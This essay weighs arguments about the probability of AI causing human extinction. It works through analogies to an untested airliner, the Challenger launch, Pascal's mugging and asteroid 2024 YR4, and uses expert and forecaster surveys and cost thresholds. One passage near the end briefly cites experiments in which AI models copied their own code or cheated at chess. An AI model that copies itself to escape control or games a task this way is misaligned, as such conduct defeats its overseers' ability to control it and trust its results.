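Suppose the plane is a new design that has never flown, and half the engineers say they have a bad feeling about it that they can't back up with a calculation. Most people would refuse to board, because they would take the engineers' unease as a sign that something may be wrong, even without a reliable estimate of the chance of a crash.

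The critics can answer that we trust uneasy aircraft engineers because their profession has been right about planes so often. The two sides differ over how reliable AI researchers' unease is as a sign of danger. If it is about as reliable as an aircraft engineer's, the comparison holds up without any statistics, but if it is no more reliable than a stranger's, the passenger has learned nothing about the plane from it.

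Giansiracusa gives a reason to discount it. Airlines profit from getting people to their destination safely, he says, while AI experts benefit when people think AI is immensely powerful. Some people see that motive in Hubinger's post, because it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The suspicion is reasonable about a company's staff, but it fits Coxon less well because he had just resigned. It also doesn't explain why conference authors with little interest in the subject gave the same median as the rest.

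In May 2023, Sundin objected that the airplane in the analogy did not exist. He argued that nobody knew how to build superintelligence, so asking AI researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. AI has advanced a lot since then. His comparison also doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe, because the Wright brothers' ignorance would not have made jumbo jets safe.

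### Forecasters with a track record

A passenger who finds expertise in AI insufficient might prefer people who are good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent. The AI experts' median was several times higher, and people who study existential risks in general had the highest median of any group, at 4.75 percent.

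The medians don't show how much the respondents disagreed. After leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

Superforecasters have earned some trust on elections and wars, but AI progress has surprised them. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the tournament's near-term forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. An AI reached it in July 2025. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

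The median expert in a newer panel gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Ten months later, on the day Coxon made his warning public, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). One early success doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast, but it is another case of AI advancing faster than experts expected.

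Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities have not necessarily underestimated its dangers. Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that AI's achievements are impressive and still finds predictions of extinction irresponsible. But the forecasters' errors weaken any low estimate of the danger that assumes powerful AI is far off.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment by the tournament's organizers, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". One of the organizers, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants. Grace adds that researchers who meant 0.0001 percent would have rounded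 it to 0 or 1, not to 5. She also notes that nobody knows which way of asking produces more accurate answers.

### Why ignorance is no reason to board

Even if the critics are right that nobody can put a trustworthy number on the risk, Scott Alexander argued in March 2023 that we can't conclude it is safe to ignore. He called that inference the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that we should press ahead. Alexander thought Cowen was in effect saying that the situation is completely uncertain, and therefore everything will be fine.

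His counterexample is an enormous alien starship that astronomers spot heading for Earth. Nobody has records of earlier starships or a theory of what their crews want. Every objection to a P(doom) therefore applies equally to the chance that the ship will destroy us, but hardly anyone would conclude that the ship is harmless.

Toby Ord, who researches AI governance at Oxford, made a similar point in July 2026 about when powerful AI will arrive. He imagined a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others say ten years or more. He argued that the town should plan an evacuation in case the eruption comes soon, and also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them, rather than pick the forecast it likes best. Ord worries that politicians hear "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

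The mathematician Timothy Gowers has acted on this reasoning. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives on average.

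Grace argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that lets a technology go ahead is betting that the harm will be small, whether or not anyone writes down a probability.

Not knowing how large a risk is doesn't make it large. If it did, anyone could justify grounding any plane by making up a danger that nobody can measure. The starship is frightening because people can see it, and because whoever built it must be far more powerful than we are. Someone who uses the story has to show that AI is more like the starship than like a made-up danger. The unease of the people building AI is some evidence of that, and so is the speed at which AI has overtaken forecasts.

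The reply therefore shows that a lack of data doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, but it doesn't establish Hubinger's 10 percent. According to Axios, people inside a lab can use a figure like that as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Hubinger meant only that, his critics are wrong to read the figure as a statistic, though he was unwise to present it that way.

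Refusing to board requires only a rough lower bound on the risk, enough for some confidence that it is above the threshold for precaution. Boarding requires confidence that the risk is below that threshold, and someone who insists that nobody can know the odds has no more basis for saying that than for saying it is above.

### How far the ten percent can fall

The threshold rule shows how low the lower bound can be. The precaution here is staying off the plane, which removes the whole risk of dying in the crash, so r is 1. L can be set at $10 million, the value American agencies place on a life. C is what the trip is worth to the traveler beyond the fare. The traveler should stay home if the chance of a crash is above C / L.

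| What the trip is worth | Stay home if the risk is above | How far 10% must fall before boarding makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1,000-fold |
| $10,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 100-fold |
| $100,000 | 1% (1 in 100) | 10-fold |
| $1,000,000 | 10% (1 in 10) | It needn't fall |

A traveler with an ordinary reason to fly, such as a vacation worth $1,000, should refuse to board until the risk is below 1 in 10,000. That advice would hold even if the engineers' estimate were 500 times too high. Real airliners are far below that threshold, which is why people board them without thinking. The lower rows probably make boarding look too attractive, because agencies derive the $10 million from what people will pay to avoid very small risks, and most people would want far more than $1 million to accept a one-in-ten chance of death.

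The dispute over surveys matters much less at this threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 percent is 40 times the risk worth taking for the vacation, so even the most skeptical large group in the tournament should not board. Only people who put the risk below 1 in 10,000 should. Some tournament participants did, including some near one in a million, but that is a very confident claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody's hunch deserves special trust counts against these low estimates too.

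### When the estimate is a range

If the traveler can only say that the risk is between 0.1 and 30 percent, the decision about the $1,000 vacation stays the same, because the whole range is above the threshold.

For a trip worth $100,000 the threshold is 1 percent, which falls inside the range. The traveler then has to average the possible risks, and the high end of the range contributes most to that average. If the traveler thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the average is about 3.1 percent, and staying home is right even though the plane is very probably fine. Boarding would be right only if the traveler were at least about 97 percent sure of the low figure.

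Some of the researchers also gave very high figures, which raised the averages. In 2023 the median answers were 5 or 10 percent, but the averages were between 14 and 19 percent. Anyone who uses those averages has to decide how much to trust the highest answers.

An inspection can also be valuable when the risk is given as a range. Suppose engineers could find out for certain whether the risk on the $100,000 trip is 0.1 or 30 percent, with a nine in ten chance that it is 0.1 percent. If they found the lower risk, the traveler would board and come out $90,000 ahead, after subtracting $10,000 for the remaining risk. If they found the higher one, the traveler would stay home. The inspection is therefore worth up to $81,000. This is the strongest argument for what Harari and colleagues were asking for, and it works for people who think the plane is probably safe. The same inspection is worth nothing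 on the $1,000 vacation, because the traveler wouldn't board even at a risk of 0.1 percent.

The losses from holding back on AI are much harder to estimate than the value of a vacation. A precaution that halves the risk and sacrifices only 0.05 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent, so it is worth taking anywhere in the range. A drastic precaution that also halves the risk but sacrifices 5 percent is worth taking only if the probability is above 10 percent.

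Whether the drastic precaution is worth taking depends on how likely one assumes each value in the range to be. If every value between 0.1 and 30 percent is equally likely, the average is about 15 percent and the precaution is worth it. If instead the risk is as likely to be between 0.1 and 1 percent as between 1 and 10 percent, with the same pattern continuing up to 30, the average is about 5 percent and the precaution isn't worth it. Nobody has data that favors either assumption, so Giansiracusa's objection applies fully when the precaution is this drastic.

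## The Challenger launch and Pascal's mugging: how small a risk can be ignored

Some critics put the risk from AI far below even the superforecasters' 0.4 percent. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million may well ask whether it deserves any attention. Two analogies support opposite answers. One is to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after managers overruled engineers who had warned them. The other is to a fictional philosopher who hands his wallet to an unarmed mugger who promises him an enormous reward.

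### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offers the title as a slogan against ignoring such risks, and wants it to be as catchy as "correlation is not causation", which scientists and journalists use to remember another common mistake.

Price borrows his examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room tests many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home someone with a heart attack is far worse than running an unnecessary test. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistake would do more harm. Price concludes that with AI the burden falls on anyone who wants to ignore the danger, since ignoring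 it wrongly could kill eight billion people.

He was responding to a June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that visions of an all-powerful AI drive countries to compete for it, attract investment to tech firms and weaken the case for regulating them. It dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives". Price and Connelly (2023) replied that July, in *Nature and the Machines*, that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out, let alone with the certainty that a loss of this size demands. Nature printed a letter from Price and Connelly that October.

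Price is right that a danger doesn't become small because talking about it helps tech firms. He also briefly answers the complaint that doomsday talk distracts from present harms by saying that people can worry about both. But one of the editors' reasons doesn't depend on the danger being small. If talk of an all-powerful AI speeds up an arms race, the warnings do harm and may even add to the risk. Price treats this argument as a slur on the motives of worried scientists and doesn't answer the point itself.

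The courtroom example also shows that the burden of proof depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Research into a danger that turns out to be imaginary wastes some money, so it's easy to agree with Price that skeptics should have to justify doing none. Halting AI over an imaginary danger would do far more harm, so the people calling for a halt have to justify their position too.

### The night before the launch

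Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose two booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber O-rings. On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees, and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of the seals and turned the grease behind them jet black.

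In a conference call that evening, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, told NASA not to launch below 53 degrees. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that sealing a gap with a cold O-ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

During the call someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. No shuttle had launched in such cold, and another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 degrees. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the parts himself and that the leak on the earlier cold flight was much worse. Lawrence Mulloy of NASA asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against it.

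Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch. The shuttle exploded the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

Lund told the commission that his company had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening the roles switched without his noticing, and his engineers tried to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, suggested to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the seals held even on the day of the disaster, so no one could have correctly proved that they would all fail.

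Heeding the engineers' warning, even without proof that they were right, would have required only a short delay. NASA had already postponed the launch by a day because of high winds, and a warmer morning would have come soon.

(The story is famous because it ended badly. Engineers must also have objected to plenty of launches that went fine, and nobody holds an inquiry into those, so Challenger can't tell us how often such warnings are right. But when waiting costs a day and not waiting may cost seven lives, the warnings can be wrong most of the time and still be worth heeding.)

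### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

After the accident, Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and management said 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Earlier rockets had failed far more often than that, on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might get the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials had answered that the shuttle, unlike those rockets, carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, so the engineers' estimate was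 about right.

Managers had also reassured themselves with a calculation. On the cold flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests showed that a ring would still seal until the damage was three times as deep, so the managers claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through. The bridge is still standing, but its designers never meant the beam to crack at all, and until they know why it did, they can't predict how deep the next crack will be.

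People could make the same mistake with AI. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, which is reassuring about systems like those people have already used, but much less so about more powerful ones, especially if current systems already do things their developers didn't intend.

### From the shuttle to the airliner

Price concedes several differences between Challenger and AI. One is that Boisjoly and his colleagues worked on the very boosters they were worried about. Many leading AI scientists are worried too, but Price wrote in 2023 that they had less direct expertise because artificial general intelligence was "not launching tomorrow". This difference matters a good deal because Boisjoly could show photographs of a particular seal, whereas Hubinger gave his 10 percent estimate without explaining how the outcome would happen.

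NASA also had committees whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, though they did it badly. In 2023 nobody had that job for AI, so Price thought the responsibility fell on other influential institutions, including Nature.

Price thinks the biggest difference between the two cases is the number of lives at risk, and it strengthens his argument. Challenger carried seven people, while AI could kill eight billion, so he wants a much stricter standard than NASA's. He suggests the standard of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. Price calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The superforecasters' estimate is 40,000 times higher than that bound.

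It isn't clear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a new model, a year of development or the whole transition to superintelligence. Airliners also didn't start out with a risk of 1 in 10 million. Three of the first commercial jets, the de Havilland Comets, broke up in the air in the 1950s, and the manufacturer strengthened the cabins after studying what had gone wrong. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in the last fifty years. If regulators had demanded today's safety record in advance, nobody would have flown. Price could reply that the airline industry survived its crashes and could learn from them, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

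There is also a gap in the step from seven people to eight billion. A vacation worth $1,000 justifies a crash risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for each passenger, whether the plane has ten seats or three hundred, because every extra seat adds a vacation as well as a life. More people at risk lower the bar only if the cost of the precaution doesn't grow along with them. The cost of safety research doesn't, but the cost of giving up new cures does, since billions of people would have benefited from those. (Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and anyone who counts that as a loss will want a lower bar in both cases.)

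### When the calculation itself is wrong

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that only the lithium-6 in the bomb would contribute to the blast, but the lithium-7 reacted too. Nielsen writes that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though people still dispute how many.

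The designers' mistake was in the physics they assumed, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped. Eight years earlier, other physicists had concluded that such a bomb could not set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill nearly everything on Earth. Nielsen is glad that physicists were wrong about the lithium rather than the nitrogen.

Mistakes like this limit how small a risk anyone can claim by argument alone. Suppose that a careful calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, and that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error. If the true risk is 1 percent when the calculation is wrong, the overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Errors would have to be a hundred times rarer to bring the overall chance down to Price's 1 in 10 million. Airlines can show that they meet his standard by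 counting flights, but to show the same for a new technology, its defenders would have to reason more reliably than people generally do.

This argument can be pushed too far, as a skeptic points out in From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*. Extremely low probabilities can be sensible. The chance of twenty coins all landing heads is below one in a million, and for forty coins it is below one in a trillion. Yet many people feel that the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe can't reasonably be put below about 1 percent.

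We can trust the probabilities for coin flips because we know that one flip doesn't affect the next. We know nothing comparable about AI, so the skeptic relies on history, in which scientific and industrial revolutions have always slowed down before producing anything like superintelligence. That history is a reason to lower one's estimate, but it can't support a figure like one in a million, particularly when forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

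### Pascal hands over his wallet

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because belief requires little sacrifice and heaven would be infinitely good. One standard reply, which Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats, is that many religions promise eternal bliss. Another is to distrust any calculation that contains infinity.

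In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with a version of Pascal's wager without infinite payoffs and named it Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), in which Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet anyway and promises to return the next day with ten times what is in it. Pascal puts the chance that he will do so at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal sensibly still refuses, because he believes larger promises less and doubts that the man has that much money.

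Then the mugger claims to have magical powers and to come from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal admits that this is possible, and puts the chance that the mugger both has the powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. At Pascal's odds, that is an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

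His earlier defense fails because a magician can keep a much larger promise about as easily as a smaller one. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains that a promise of 10^100 times as much is less credible, but not 10^100 times less credible. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by stakes without limiting the stakes will therefore pay whoever promises the most.

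Price's principle has the same problem. He names no chance so small that we could ignore it however great the loss. (His 1 in 10 million is the most risk he would accept from AI, not the least he would worry about.) The threshold rule shows how low the bar can go. At $10 million a life, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. If a precaution would remove the whole risk of losing them, the rule sets these thresholds:

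| Cost of the precaution | Worth paying if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| $8 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $8 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| $8 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| $8 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

On these rough figures, Price's bar is right for a precaution that costs $8 billion, but a thousand times too low for one that costs $8 trillion. The bottom row corresponds to Pascal's mugging, since paying a stranger who asks for $8 to save humanity would be justified even if he were only as believable as the man from the Seventh Dimension.

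Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, removes the magic as well. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the story about the brewery one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people may live in the future, so buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives on average.

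After the descendant pays, the mugger points out that driving to one grocery store rather than another might mean colliding with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant protests that he could tell an equally silly story about the other store, so the risks must cancel out. The mugger replies that they needn't cancel exactly, and that with so much at stake even the smallest difference should decide where he shops. This is the critics' best case against multiplying probabilities by stakes without setting a probability below which risks can be ignored. The argument uses only ordinary facts and a rule that many careful people accept, but it implies that the descendant must consider extinction whenever he buys groceries.

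### Whether ten percent is a mugging

In April 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow shared a stage in Montreal with Bengio, who insisted that the mere possibility that superhuman AI would do terrible things made it irresponsible not to act. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow calls this an AI version of Pascal's wager and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says that people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build such an AI, and that however much they spend without success, believers can always say it will take a little more.

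That is a fair question for investors, but it doesn't really apply to Bengio, because the $1.4 trillion went into building AI, not guarding against it. The comparison with Pascal does fit the argument as Doctorow reports it, because if a mere possibility were enough reason to act, we would also have to give the stranger in the pub his pint.

Bengio's own estimate, however, is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent. Nobody needs a vast future or an exotic decision theory to worry about chances like these, any more than the passenger does at the airport. AISafety.info points out that the usual argument is that disaster is fairly likely, not that people should overlook how unlikely it is. Anyone with a good reason to think it extremely unlikely should give that reason,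 and comparing the argument to Pascal's isn't one. Doctorow's reason is that he doesn't believe today's statistical techniques will ever lead to intelligence, and the real disagreement is about whether he is right.

Critics can answer that a made-up 10 percent is no better than a made-up trillionth. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of three factors: the chance of the hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. For AI, what is exposed is every human life until the sun burns out, which he grants is a lot. But the hazard is just "AI", a word he thinks has too many meanings to be useful here. If the huge value of what is exposed is making up for a hazard that nobody has defined, the argument works like the mugger's. People who cite 10 percent can avoid this by saying what they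 think would happen and why.

### When one person's effect is tiny

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high P(doom) doesn't fully answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to rig the coin so that everyone goes to heaven, in return for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he says this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50 percent.

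His reply fails because handing over the wallet would only change that chance. In the threshold rule, p is large here, but r, the share of the risk that the precaution removes, is almost zero. Someone considering giving up a career to work on AI safety therefore needs to know how much difference one more person makes. Thornley is optimistic about this because he thinks almost anyone is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

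A commenter on Thornley's post objects that people mostly argue about what governments should do, and a government can plainly affect the risk. That seems right, so the charge of Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to treaties and laws. Another commenter adds that small contributions can add up. Suppose it took 10,000 mathematicians to reduce the risk by the tenth of a percentage point that Gowers discusses. Each would account for a change of only one in 10 million, but if they all dismissed their contributions as too small to matter, the risk would stay the same.

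But the sum works only if the contributions are separate. If a million people each give the mugger a wallet, he is no more likely to have magical powers, and either they all get their reward or none of them does. AI safety research is partly like this. If nobody can make superintelligence safe, 10,000 researchers will fail together. They could even do harm. Nielsen argues that much of the work on making AI systems behave also makes them easier to sell, which speeds up the development of more dangerous ones. So someone choosing a career should ask whether their chance of making a difference is small because many people share a big job or because the whole plan is unlikely to work.

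### Where to stop

The simplest defense against Pascal's mugging is to ignore any chance below some fixed level, but it is hard to decide what that level should be. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one in a million is still too high to ignore. An airliner's engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse for it, and nobody thinks they are foolish to do so.

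Wherever the cut-off is set, people can get under it by cutting a risk into slices. The post estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a chance of serious injury of about 8 in a million. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, you could ignore that risk at every crossing. But after seventy years of crossing one road a day this way, your chance of having been seriously injured would be nearly one in five. The obvious fix is to judge the habit instead of the single crossing, but then somebody has to decide which actions belong together. The post settles for "at least one reasonable way to slice it", so the result depends heavily on what counts as reasonable.

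The economist Robin Hanson suggested a sliding scale, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. The more people you could supposedly save by some action, the less you should believe it, because hardly anyone is ever in a position to affect so many. If the penalty grows as fast as the number of people, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make us dismiss such claims even when they are likely enough to act on. One person does sometimes hold that much power. Nielsen mentions Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, each of whom made a choice during the Cold War that stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. Either man might have chosen wrongly if he had doubted the stakes because such choices are so rare.

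Perhaps the most natural defense is to ask for evidence. Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, imagines a con artist who claims to be an alien in need of vast resources. Cohen would reply that he is willing in principle to help, but that giving to a fraud would leave him with nothing for a real alien who came later. A commenter on the forum post proposes acting on a tiny chance if solid evidence supports it, as with the chance that one vote decides an election, and heavily discounting a chance that somebody has more or less made up.

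If solid evidence means a measured probability, this rule would have allowed the Challenger launch, because Boisjoly had no such probability to give when NASA asked him for numbers. He did have blackened grease, stiff rubber and an account of how the seal would fail. Bostrom's mugger offers his pale face and black clothes as signs that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. The experiments that Bengio cites, in which AI models copied their own code or cheated at chess, are much more like the grease than the mugger's clothes. They show that something isn't working as its designers intended, though such failures are still a long way from extinction.

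## Deflecting an asteroid

A month after the plane essay appeared, Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) used the same survey in a different analogy. In it, astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and half of them give it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. You might expect humanity to rush to deflect it. Half of AI researchers give AI at least the same chance of causing extinction, Tegmark writes, yet the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

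Tegmark was one of Russell's co-authors on the 2014 article about aliens. His title refers to a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to save the Earth but lose out to lobbyists and celebrity gossip.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell also imagines an asteroid, due to hit in 2069, fifty years after the book came out. He thinks nobody would call it too soon to worry and the world would start an emergency project at once. This repeats the point about preparation time from his analogy of alien visitors, but readers don't have to guess the visitors' intentions.

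Nobody can avoid the risk from an asteroid by staying home, as the plane's passenger could, so people have to take precautions together. Tegmark and Russell argue that AI is similar because experts warn of a disaster that would affect everyone, and that everyone should therefore join in preventing it now.

In early 2025 astronomers and governments had to deal with a real asteroid that might hit the Earth, though a much smaller one.

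### Eight weeks with 2024 YR4

On December 27, 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, later named 2024 YR4, that had passed the Earth two days earlier. It was between 40 and 90 meters across, big enough to damage a city but far too small to threaten humanity. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the first calculations gave it about a 0.05 percent chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimate then rose for seven weeks.

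| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | 0.05% | Routine tracking began |
| January 29, 2025 | 1.3% | Astronomers formally warned the United Nations |
| February 5 | 1.6% | Space agencies decided it was too early to recommend a mission |
| February 18 | 3.1% | The chance peaked |
| February 19 | 1.5% | New observations halved it |
| February 20 | 0.28% | It kept falling |
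| February 24 | 0.004% | Astronomers declared the danger over |

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the asteroid's peak chance of hitting Earth was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of its size or larger. Six days after the peak, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 1 in 26,000.

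The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall in the estimated chance of impact as a well-understood pattern. Astronomers work out all the orbits that fit their observations, which gives a long band of places where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact. The chance of impact is roughly the share of that band that the Earth covers. New observations shorten the band, so the chance rises while the Earth is still inside it. Once the band no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

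At least 63 observatories and other instruments took part, from an amateur's 26-centimeter telescope in Japan to the James Webb Space Telescope. The response used telescope time and many people's working hours, but nobody built a spacecraft for it. ESA asked whether NASA's Lucy probe, which is on a mission to asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, could observe the asteroid. Lucy's team thought it might be feasible but risky and expensive. Ground-based telescopes could improve the estimate just as much within a month, so nobody made a formal request.

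Ground telescopes could follow the asteroid only until April or May, when it would become too faint to see. It would not return until 2028, four years before the possible impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies plan responses to asteroids, therefore agreed to reconsider a mission by the time the asteroid faded from view. Borzych writes that planning could have started then with little time lost.

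### Cheap steps first

The agencies had agreed on most of this in advance. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets international thresholds, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) adds American thresholds for launching spacecraft.

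| Step | Chance of impact above | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a formal warning | 1% | Larger than 10 meters |
| Start planning possible missions | 1% | Larger than 50 meters, due within 50 years |
| Consider sending a spacecraft to study it (US) | 1% | As above, with enough time to get there |
| Prepare people on the ground | 10% | Larger than 20 meters, due within 20 years |
| Consider deflecting it (US) | 10% | Due within 50 years, and the conditions below |

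The advisory group calls the 1 percent line a compromise between being overly alarmist and warning people too late. The American council expects a deflection mission to cost $400 million to $800 million. It recommends considering one only if the mission is feasible, is much more likely to help than to make things worse, and would be substantially less likely to succeed if delayed to get a better estimate. The impact would also have to threaten about a hundred or more American lives, or cost the country more than the mission. A small spacecraft sent only to observe the asteroid might cost around $70 million, and scientists would learn from it even if the asteroid was going to miss.

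These thresholds are nonbinding guidance. The asteroid 2024 YR4 had an impact probability above 1 percent and was probably larger than 50 meters, but the space agencies held off on formal planning.

NASA tested whether deflection works without waiting for an asteroid to pose a threat. In September 2022 its DART mission, which cost about $325 million, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that circles a larger one and posed no danger to anyone. The collision shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about 32 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the site in late 2026 and found a crater the size of a stadium, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact*.

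So the staged response applies to particular asteroids. Governments pay for the telescopes, and paid for the deflection test, because an asteroid might turn up someday. Anyone who cites asteroids as a reason to wait for evidence about AI should accept equivalent spending on research into AI safety and ways of detecting dangerous behavior.

### Where AI is different

At its peak, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was 3.1 percent according to NASA, 2.8 percent according to ESA and 2.3 percent according to NEODyS, an Italian group. Estimates of P(doom) vary far more, and there is no agreed set of observations that would bring them together. The astronomers in Tegmark's story disagree about the danger much as AI researchers do, unlike the astronomers who tracked 2024 YR4.

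The official thresholds apply only to data that astronomers have verified. A critic can therefore agree that a 10 percent risk would justify preparing for the worst but deny that AI has reached even the 1 percent threshold, because nobody has verified a figure for AI. The lack of a verified figure does not show that AI is safe, though.

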